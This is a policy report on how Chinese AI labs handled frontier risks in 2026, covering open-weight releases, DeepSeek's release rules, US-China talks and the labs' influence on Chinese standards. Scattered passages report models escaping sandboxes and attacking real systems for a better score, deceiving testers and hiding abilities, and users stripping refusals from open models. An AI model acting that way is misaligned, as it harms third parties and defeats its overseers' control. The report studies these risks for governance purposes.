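Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July, before anyone in China had set the example. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but the British and American testers also found limits to its abilities. Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code, meaning any commands the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off.

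*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes this as a hint that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. The result became less reassuring a month later, when GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark, at least in Zhipu's own tests. Even Kimi K3, the weaker model, had completed an attack on a simulated company network.

In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, apparently without a pause like Zhipu's, and asked people to use it responsibly. The model did better than GLM-5.3 on CyberGym and about as well on ExploitGym. The two companies may have tested under different conditions, but the models clearly had similar abilities. If GLM-5.3 was dangerous enough to justify two weeks of testing with outside partners, V4.1-Flash probably was too.

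In October, Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability instead of delaying the release of its weights. This suits open release better than training a model to refuse, because users can remove the refusals. Doing so with GLM-5.3 restores its full ability to attack software, while Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have only the skills Moonshot left in. Someone could try to teach it the missing skills, but that would likely take more expertise and computing power than removing a refusal. Honest defenders also lose those skills, though, and Tang wants open models to help defenders.

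MiniMax came closest to Zhipu's pattern in December, and in some ways went further. It launched its M4 model with access only through its own services. *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026) reports that by 4 December the public repository held a technical report and a notice that the weights were coming soon, but no weights or licence. MiniMax (2026) was already describing M4 as at the frontier of open-source models.

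MiniMax had good reason to be careful, because in its tests M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes with no publicly reported breaks. The model also found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used code, and combined flaws to escape its sandbox and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company then strengthened its defences. Ma reports that MiniMax restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a few approved research institutions in China. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) adds that the company is keeping a separate code-breaking model for internal use, though CoinLab, a cryptocurrency site, is not an ideal source for this.

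MiniMax went further than Zhipu by publishing these findings, which let outsiders see what the company was worried about. But its solution is far from Tang's idea of security through broad participation. A Chinese university might get the full M4 to look for flaws, while a foreign hospital running the same vulnerable software would have to use the weaker version.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | Main measure against misuse |
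|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July | Open | Safeguards that did not stop hacking attempts in tests |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Open after about two weeks | Testing with security partners; licence condition for large hosts |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September | Open | Request for responsible use |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | Open | Reduced hacking ability |
| Qwen4-Max | November | Closed | Access only through Alibaba |
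| MiniMax M4 | December | Promised, not yet public on 4 December | Restricted abilities; separate access for approved Chinese institutions |

Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is the most effective measure in the table, because the company can still change or withdraw the model. But the decision is weak evidence that Alibaba was worried about misuse, since the company sells cloud computing and a closed flagship keeps customers on its servers. ByteDance has kept most of its models closed for years. The labs that talk most about the dangers of open weights are the ones that still publish them, which makes sense because a company with closed models doesn't have to justify publishing weights.

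Several labs became more careful in the autumn, but each chose its own method instead of settling into the GLM-5.3 pattern. Zhipu has not yet had to decide whether to repeat the pause for a new flagship. Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, may slip to 2027 because of American restrictions on chips and on copying from American models, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026).

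### DeepSeek's rules for open weights

On 3 December DeepSeek published release rules of the kind Zhipu had lacked in August. Its 12-page policy summary keeps the commitment to open weights but requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights, so a model may be offered online without its weights being approved for release. Before any open release, DeepSeek will test the model without its server filters for risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation, and loss of control.

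DeepSeek then compares the model with its rivals in each area and assigns it a level:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open model already available. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its standard safety evaluations.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it is to a red line, reduce the risks, consider a phased release and get approval from its ethics committee.
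- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models in at least one area. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the analysis shows a safety margin below the red line, and the committee must approve.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts. The staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release.

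DeepSeek's own V4.1-Flash matched or beat GLM-5.3 on two hacking tests, so it would probably have been at least L2 in September. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, which suggests L3, but was far behind at exploiting them, which suggests L2. The policy sets no numerical limits, so experts would have to judge which result mattered more.

Comparing models with their rivals makes sense because criminals gain little from a model that is slightly worse at hacking than a good one they can already download. Moonshot used the same reasoning for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the levels move whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 60 is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If another company releases an open model that scores 65 the following week, the DeepSeek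 model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval, although it is as dangerous as before.

The red lines should prevent the worst outcome, because they concern what a model could help someone do, however it compares with rival models. But the policy requires the red-line analysis only for L2 and L3. If a careless lab published a model that crossed a red line, other labs using DeepSeek's rules could publish slightly weaker models that also crossed it, and might catch the problem only through their standard evaluations.

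DeepSeek also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so is less dangerous than one that often tries. The distinction is useful for a hosted model but less reassuring for one with open weights, because other people can train the tendency back in.

刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek has made its own promises somewhat easier to check, since it must confirm in the model card for each future release which risks it evaluated and explain why it released the model. It has not promised to publish its full analysis for L3 models, which is the analysis outsiders would most want to see.

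## What part do the labs play in international governance?

DeepSeek's release policy applies only to DeepSeek, so limiting every developer would require an agreement between countries, above all China and the United States. Chinese labs have signed a few international commitments and sent people to conferences, but officials and academics have done most of the talking. No lab is known to have taken part in the government talks.

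### Which companies took part?

The table covers companies only, leaving out the officials and academics who usually represent China. It is incomplete, so a company missing from a row may still have sent somebody.

| Setting | What Chinese companies did |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Alibaba and Tencent attended |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Zhipu signed the safety commitments |
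| Paris summit, February 2025 | MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments three days before it |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Shanghai, July 2025 | A co-founder of StepFun signed the statement |
| World AI Conference, July 2025 | Companies' revised safety commitments gained a promise to join global dialogues |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | No role established |
| World AI Conference, July 2026 | Frontier developers joined workshops and policy discussions |
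| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | No role found |
| US-China government talks, 2024 and 2026 | No role found |

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West, along with policy advisers and a few people from industry. The fourth meeting since 2023, held in Shanghai in July 2025, produced a statement called the Shanghai Consensus. It warned that future systems may deceive people and escape their control, and that some existing ones already show the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' safety measures. It called for safety assurances from frontier developers, global red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, and investment in systems that are safe by design.

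Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the statement. Concordia AI's partial list of signatories names only one executive of a Chinese AI company, Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun. Concordia AI's own chief executive also signed. Zhu's signature did not commit StepFun to anything, and the statement's first request was addressed to companies far larger than StepFun.

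### The Shanghai conference

The World AI Conference gives Chinese labs an international audience at home, but in 2025 others did most of the talking about safety. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance that year, one more than in 2024. CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad on AI safety, ran the first plenary session on the subject. There, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Concordia AI's account of the main sessions includes no speech on safety by the head of a Chinese AI company, though Zhou Bowen, who runs a government-supported laboratory, did speak.

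The labs were more visible in 2026. Paul Triolo, a contributor to Graylin et al., saw major frontier developers take part in technical workshops and international discussions alongside Tsinghua University, CAICT and TC260. He does not name the developers or say what they proposed.

Several people at the conference told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A more modest idea, from a session on AGI cooperation, was for countries to keep their own rules but agree on what counts as an AI incident, how to report one and how to judge its severity. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid collisions and misunderstandings while remaining enemies. Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United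 States would keep its word.

The companies' clearest international demand was commercial. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying to get off American restriction lists, and Graylin heard this request more often than any other. Chinese companies can evidently lobby a foreign government when they care enough about an issue, but none is known to have lobbied as hard for a safety agreement.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

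Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the 2025 conference. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, on 16 July 2026. The reported founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy joined.

WAICO is mainly about access to AI. Its agenda covers training and helping developing countries obtain computing power and data. Graylin thinks China intends it as a rival to Western-led institutions, but finds that WAICO's programme closely matches what the United Nations wants to fund. He recommends that Western countries take part as observers and help with evaluation standards, which could give WAICO a larger role in safety than it has now.

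WAICO's members are governments, and neither Graylin nor the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* describe a formal role for companies. The labs could still benefit. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in the *Forum*, sees WAICO as a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI technology. If it trained civil servants in Laos on Qwen or DeepSeek models, their ministries might keep using those models for years. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have not been especially successful, and she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she is convinced by WAICO.

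### The US-China talks

The Chinese and American governments held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planner and the CAC, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The talks produced no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal discussions of AI risks until 2026.

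China and America agreed to resume talks on AI when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that China's ambassador in Washington spoke more broadly of checking the brakes before setting off. Trump was less committed, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor.

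Quartz (2026) reported that in July China was still deciding which ministry officials to send, and that it wanted technical rather than political talks. Technical talks would seem to require people who build models. The government may have asked the labs for advice privately, but there is no public sign that it did.

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two results on AI: a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, and a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The White House called the first a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's list uses only "AI", so the two sides had apparently not settled on a term.

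A larger gap is that the White House fact sheet does not define an "incident", as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the dialogue must not drift towards "global governance". This puts Washington at odds with China, which wants the United Nations to play the central part.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to set up "minimum guardrails". Xinhua mentions no such agreement, and without better evidence the safer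 assumption is that there wasn't one. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips remained unresolved.

The dialogue's next session was due in November. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Officials may have met elsewhere, or may count the leaders' conversation as the session. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cautions against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation that will limit what either country builds, and says even agreed red lines on cyberattacks and biosecurity are too much to hope for in the next phase.

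### Who came to dinner

American AI companies were much closer to these events than Chinese ones were. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were on the 134-person guest list for the White House state dinner in September. The Chinese delegation accounted for 19 of the guests, and Gulf Times' *China leaves business leaders at home for Washington summit* (2026) found no Chinese executives among them. When Xi visited in 2015, he brought 15 businesspeople, including Jack Ma of Alibaba.

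Beijing may not have planned the labs' absence from the dinner. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, understood that the government had wanted to bring some chief executives but ran into bureaucracy and visa problems, partly because their companies worked in sensitive fields such as AI. The Star's *Xi-Trump summit drew Chinese CEOs* (2026) suggests that some travelled to Washington anyway and did not get a seat. The absence is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing thinks of its labs.

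Chen's broader and more important explanation was that Chinese companies have little influence over their government, unlike Musk or Tim Cook of Apple, who can lobby Trump. A Chinese lab that wanted a safety agreement would have to persuade its own officials first, probably in private. Successful persuasion might leave no public trace, so the labs' influence is hard to rule out.

### How did the labs answer the call to slow down?

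On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging leading labs to improve their models more slowly. He feared that continuing at the current speed could create large-scale risks within six to twelve months. *Anthropic呼吁放缓AI能力提升，奥尔特曼与马斯克罕见响应* (罗, 2026) summarises his three proposed steps as placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating within the industry, and then coordinating worldwide. Altman and Musk backed him within days.

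The same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the Chinese government's hostile reply. In the state-run Global Times, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argued that the American companies wanted to protect their market dominance, and pointed out that they were still buying computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares.

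Amodei's request about chips gave Chinese labs a good reason to refuse. In May, American government testers had put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind the American frontier. An equal slowdown would keep DeepSeek behind, and tighter chip controls would make it harder to catch up later. DeepSeek would gain ground if only the Americans slowed down, so a Chinese lab acting only in its own interest would say nothing and carry on.

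Most of them seem to have done that. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot do not appear to have replied publicly. On 13 September, the day after the essay, Zhipu announced the fundraising of about $5 billion to fund its work on self-improvement. The timing was probably a coincidence, because a company cannot arrange a share sale of that size in a day. But Zhipu didn't change its plans, and reported its first self-improvement results four days later.

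Huawei, which makes AI chips as well as models, gave the clearest corporate answer. Its representative Eric Xu was replying to the Americans when he called on Chinese developers to speed up. He expected the Chinese to reach the same judgement as the Americans once they had caught up, according to 凤凰网. This amounts to support for slowing down, but only after China catches up, when doing so would disadvantage China less.

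Xu's premise looks doubtful after GLM-5.3 and MiniMax's M4, whose makers encountered some of these dangers without catching up completely.

At a Hong Kong forum that Kanchwala reported on 3 December, Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, said that "development is paramount". But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. His position is closer to Amodei's than it sounds, because Amodei's latest essay proposes limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, the process most likely to produce such systems.

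Xue Lan, the moderator, said a difficulty with Gao's approach is that the companies building the strongest models may not know in advance when one will cross its limits. A rule that applies only to models known to be dangerous could then come too late, which is the main argument for slowing down before anyone is sure. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests, an objection that applies to both Amodei and Zhipu.

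### Groundwork or harmless talk?

Some people see the meetings of scientists and companies as preparation for agreements between governments. Others think governments tolerate these meetings because nothing said there is binding.

The incident channel is the best evidence for the first view. In July 2025, Concordia AI, two Tsinghua University centres, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. People from industry attended, but the meeting's rules kept their names private. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, the deputy director of one of the Tsinghua centres, called for the two countries to set up ways to communicate about AI incidents, and four months later they agreed to do so.

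No public evidence shows that either government took the idea from the workshop, though the order of events suggests a link. Stan reports that American officials proposed an alert system in talks before the summit, and governments have used crisis hotlines for decades. Even if the workshop helped, the credit would go mostly to academics and think tanks.

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is a firmer agreement, but it is weaker evidence that scientists or labs influence international governance. Concordia AI credits the statement to the government talks held that May. Geopolitechs found no major results from those talks and does not connect them to the statement. Neither source describes a contribution from scientists or labs.

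Scientists do have a way to reach China's leaders. Zheng Nanning, a former university president, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he told the Shanghai conference that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control. What he told the Politburo is not public, but if he gave the same warning there, its members heard about the dangers of recursive self-improvement more than a year before Zhipu announced its first results in that area.

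The best textual evidence for the second view is a promise to join global dialogues, which the AIIA, the Chinese industry alliance, added to its safety commitments in 2025. A lab could keep that promise by sending one employee to a conference each year. The Shanghai Consensus called for much more, but none of its red lines appear among the outcomes Xinhua lists from the September summit.

The two views are compatible, because an official may allow a meeting that has no downside and later borrow an idea from it. There is little evidence of scientists' influence and even less of the labs' influence. No public text or account traces any of these agreements to a Chinese company.

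The incident channel could change that, because it would depend on the labs for information. Suppose an AI agent at Zhipu escaped during training and broke into an American hospital's network. Zhipu would probably know before any ministry did, and Chinese officials could warn Washington only if Zhipu told them. If Zhipu had no duty to report the escape, they might first hear of it from the Americans. Gong has called for mandatory incident reporting, and for the two countries to agree on which accidents count.

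## Do the labs and their commitments shape China's rules?

A duty to report such accidents would have to come from China's regulators. Labs can reach those regulators in several ways, including helping to write technical standards and talking privately with ministries. Companies have probably helped to soften some rules, but there is much less evidence that a lab's voluntary safety promise has ever become a rule for everyone.

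### How companies reach the rule-makers

| Route | Example | Participants on record |
|---|---|---|
| Writing standards at TC260 | Draft guide to the safe use of AI, January 2026 | ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant Group, Kuaishou, Xiaomi |
| Joining the industry alliance (AIIA) | Safety commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba |
| Responding to draft rules | Generative AI rules, 2023 | Baidu |
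| Closed meetings with ministries | Talks on exporting models, July 2026 | Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu |
| Audiences with top leaders | Party meetings in 2025 | "Leading AI pioneers", unnamed |
| Advice from scientists who run labs | TC260's AI safety group | Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory |

A place in a drafting group can matter a great deal, because TC260's standards determine what a company must test before it launches a chatbot. But the technology companies seem to have a junior role. TC260 lists 22 organisations as drafters of the January guide, with the six technology companies last, after government data centres, state testing bodies and two state-owned banks.

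In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, WG9, chaired by Zhou. Concordia AI reports that his four deputies come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, CAICT, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. None comes from a company. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's May meeting, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards. At a meeting that large, attendance alone gives a company little influence.

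At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive. His laboratory had published red lines on loss of control eight months earlier, so he has strong views and is well placed to promote them. But the government supports his laboratory, which makes his influence different from a private company's.

Other scientists move between companies, universities and the state. Tang Jie's company, Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University. Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud and now runs Zhejiang Lab, which the provincial government set up. In February 2026 he joined the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Their private advice to officials is harder to trace than a credited contribution to a draft.

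Access to leaders can also make a company more obedient. Singer and Sheehan report that China's leaders invited AI developers to high-level Party meetings after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. This gives company heads a chance to influence policy directly, but Singer and Sheehan add that companies under such close attention may hesitate to depart from what the Party seems to want, including on frontier safety.

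### What would count as influence?

Four kinds of evidence would help to show that a company had shaped a rule:

1. **The company acted first.** It made the promise or proposal before officials adopted the idea.
2. **The official text takes up its wording.** Distinctive phrases count for more than common words such as "controllable".
3. **Insiders confirm it.** Someone who took part in the drafting says where the idea came from.
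4. **The rule would otherwise have been different.** Nobody can observe this directly, but an earlier draft may show what officials intended before companies responded.

A lab making a commitment before regulators require it is, by itself, weak evidence that the lab influenced the rule. Suppose Moonshot promised in March to restrict what its agents can do, and TC260 required the same of every company in May. TC260 might have copied Moonshot, or both might have been responding to an accident in February.

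| Case | Did a company act first? | Does the official text use its wording? | Do insiders confirm it? | Would the rule otherwise have differed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in TC260's frameworks | No | No; the latest version uses Xi Jinping's | No | Probably not |
| Standards for agents, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | No | Probably not |
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Only after seeing the draft | It reflects scholars' suggestions | Partly | Probably |
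| Export controls on models, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | The ministry says it consulted companies | Possibly |
| Rules on human-like AI, 2026 | No | Unclear | No | Possibly, in some details |

### Loss of control in TC260's frameworks

TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework three times, each time during China's annual cybersecurity week in September. The framework is advisory, but it guides the standards TC260 writes afterwards. The dates make it possible to compare the framework with the companies' commitments.

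| Date | Text | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans" |
| December 2024 | AIIA commitments | Research on "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied AI |
| July 2025 | Revised AIIA commitments | Preventing risks in "frontier fields"; no mention of agents |
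| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | People keep the final decision; emergency shutdown mechanisms |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Recursive self-improvement; models that deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions |

The AIIA commitments cannot have put loss of control on the regulator's agenda, because TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) described the danger three months before the companies signed, and in much stronger terms. TC260 had also told developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training material, which the AIIA commitments do not mention. But TC260 did not treat loss of control as urgent. It listed the subject last among the risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order.

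Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments four months before TC260 released version 1.0. But Britain and South Korea announced those commitments, and one Chinese signature is weak evidence that a Chinese company influenced TC260. Scholars are more likely to have influenced it, since Singer and Sheehan found that a growing number of senior academics close to the government were raising concerns about catastrophic risks in this period.

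Version 2.0 went further. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix that puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. TC260 also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The AIIA had revised its commitments two months earlier, but the revised text contained nothing as specific as a circuit breaker for TC260 to borrow.

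Alibaba and Huawei, which had signed the AIIA commitments, appear in the acknowledgements of version 2.0. Either may have contributed to the passages on human control, or only to those on data and infrastructure. The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped explain the new version to the public. One of its researchers, Wang Yingchun, wrote a commentary for the CAC's website calling the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025). His commentary shows that the laboratory and the regulator were close, but not which of them had the idea of emphasising human control.

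TC260 issued version 3.0 of its AI safety framework in Jinan on 14 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In its preface, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively and that its speed and direction may exceed what people can foresee or control. The preface also describes models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to get a better score, which sounds very like the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face in July.

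The wording of version 3.0's principle on loss of control has a clear precedent in Xi's speech at the World AI Conference two months earlier. MIRI quotes Xi calling for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". TC260 lists the same four things in the same order, then, like Xi, calls for measures against abuse and for AI to remain under human control. The commerce ministry repeated the second half of this formula in October. Parts of the formula are older than the speech, since Singer and Sheehan had already listed monitoring, risk warning and emergency response among China's safety measures in July 2025.

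One passage in version 3.0 does resemble a company's argument. TC260 faults closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly check them. Tang had argued in July that security comes from broad participation and oversight. But TC260 also lists the weaknesses of open models, which Tang left out. Criticism of closed models also suits the Chinese government, because the country's best-known labs publish their weights, so TC260 could have made the criticism without Tang's influence.

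### Agents and the OpenClaw scare

The companies did act first on agents. Thirteen of them signed the AIIA's commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, and on 4 April TC260 made agent safety one of its six priorities for new standards.

In the two months between, OpenClaw had turned agent safety into national news. After the cybersecurity warnings of February and March, the Ministry of State Security published advice titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the agent's name. The phrase drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. People forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the emergency team's warning more than 100,000 times. TC260 itself drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the agent safely.

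TC260 would probably have made agents a priority even if no company had signed anything. Chinese standards bodies were already drafting a national standard on agent security before the scare, and Concordia AI expected OpenClaw to speed up that work. The February commitments also may not show companies taking the initiative, because the AIIA is close to the industry ministry and may have been testing an official idea on its members.

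Companies may have more influence over the details. TC260 later published a 90-page report on agents, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises. The report covers 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data and unauthorised tool use, but some of the proposed measures would limit an agent's autonomy or let people intervene.

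It is still undecided how much of this work falls on the developer, the cloud provider or the customer. Alibaba Cloud and Volcano Engine have a commercial interest in that decision, and both have helped TC260 with earlier drafts. If they change a standard, they will probably change who pays for a safeguard, and outsiders may never learn who asked for the change.

### The 2023 rules and the standards that followed

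The best evidence of companies' influence comes from the rules on generative AI. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs. No developer could have met that standard, since all chatbots make mistakes.

Singer and Sheehan describe the response as unprecedented. Scholars held roundtables and published the specific changes they wanted. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its Ernie Bot a month before, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final rules of July 2023 reflected many of the experts' suggestions. For example, they require companies to take effective steps to improve the quality of training data, a requirement companies can meet.

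The draft shows unusually clearly what officials first intended. Baidu's influence is harder to separate from that of the scholars, who wanted similar changes and argued for them in public. Parts of the government also already wanted what Baidu was asking for, and officials had their own reasons to accept the changes. ChatGPT had just shown that China was behind, the economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023.

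The national standards that followed also became less strict in places. AI Safety in China compared the drafts with the final versions of April 2025. The drafts required at least 30% of human labelling to be for security, such as teaching a model which answers to avoid. The final versions lowered this to 3%, although companies also had to train on at least 200 examples of each risk.

The same standards show how little the companies' promises on frontier risks achieved. By Colville's count, ten of the AIIA signatories helped to draft China's chatbot standards. An early technical document mentioned models that deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological and chemical weapons, but the drafters removed this passage from the draft national standard and did not restore it in the final one.

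This was the signatories' best chance to turn a promise about frontier safety into a requirement. The final text came out four months after they signed, and regulators treat it as compulsory even though it is officially "recommended". It is unclear who removed the passage, and a regulator concerned mainly with content might have cut it without any company asking. But nobody restored it, and the companies do not appear to have campaigned to restore it.

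### Export controls on models

Officials also consulted companies before proposing export controls on AI in 2026. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report of 7 July that officials had met AI companies to discuss restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. Officials were also considering whether to treat the theft or leaking of model technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

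The commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Foreign customers could still have used the models as a service. The limits would have been a drastic change for Zhipu, whose models had spread around the world as free downloads.

What the three companies told the ministry is not public. The closest thing to a stated position is Tang's memo, which Bloomberg reported five days after the Reuters story. In it, Tang argued that frontier AI should stay widely accessible. He may have been responding to his own government, but he may equally have been responding to the United States, which in June had restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most powerful models.

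On 16 October the ministry, listed as 商务部 (2026), published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It took comments until 15 November, and companies have had to register certain transfers abroad since the day of the announcement. The draft treats different kinds of export very differently:

- **Prohibited:** technology that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, adds the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for settings such as national defence.
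- **Restricted:** AI tools for finding security flaws, as well as models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are both above the size limit.
- **Automatic licence:** open-source releases and computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, among others.
- **Outside the controls:** technology that is already public, and foreign customers' use of a model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other software use it).

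This is much gentler than the limits on downloads that the ministry had discussed in July. In a statement carried by 凤凰网, the ministry's spokesperson said that officials had fully heard the views of the main companies before publishing the draft. Such official confirmation is rare, but the ministry did not say what the companies had asked for or which requests it had accepted, and it had good reason to look considerate when announcing new restrictions.

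The government could have reached the same result without any lobbying. Xi had supported open source in July, and Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Xinhua reports that the ministry promised extra help for technology exports among WAICO members, which fits that aim. The idea of controlling exports also predates 2026. TC260 had told developers in the first version of its framework that models supplied abroad must comply with export controls.

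The exemption for open source also fits badly with the ministry's safety argument. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software. Yet a company publishing a very large model with strong hacking abilities could apparently get an automatic licence, unless the model fell under one of the prohibitions. The ministry gave more weight to an interest in open release, either the labs' or the state's, than a strict reading of the danger would have allowed.

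### When the rule comes first

Companies change their products quickly when a binding rule requires it. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued final rules on human-like AI services, such as AI companions. The rules took effect on 15 July, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly withdrew some agent features that month to comply.

Industry seems to have benefited from changes made during drafting even here. The December 2025 draft covered all human-like AI, but AI Safety in China found that the final rules apply only to services offering "continuous emotional interaction" and exclude tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft required a person to take over the conversation when, for example, a user talked about suicide. The final rules instead call for "necessary intervention measures" and getting in touch with a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China had expected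 officials to remove requirements that would be hard to carry out at scale.

But the protections for children became stricter. Companies may not offer virtual partners to minors, and need a parent's consent for users under 14. Officials appear to have accepted the industry's complaints about cost and practicality but refused to compromise on children's safety.

The companies have complied with rules faster than they have kept voluntary promises. Alibaba and ByteDance adjusted their services to the rules on human-like AI within about three months, while Zhipu and MiniMax still have not published the safety frameworks that the Seoul commitments require.

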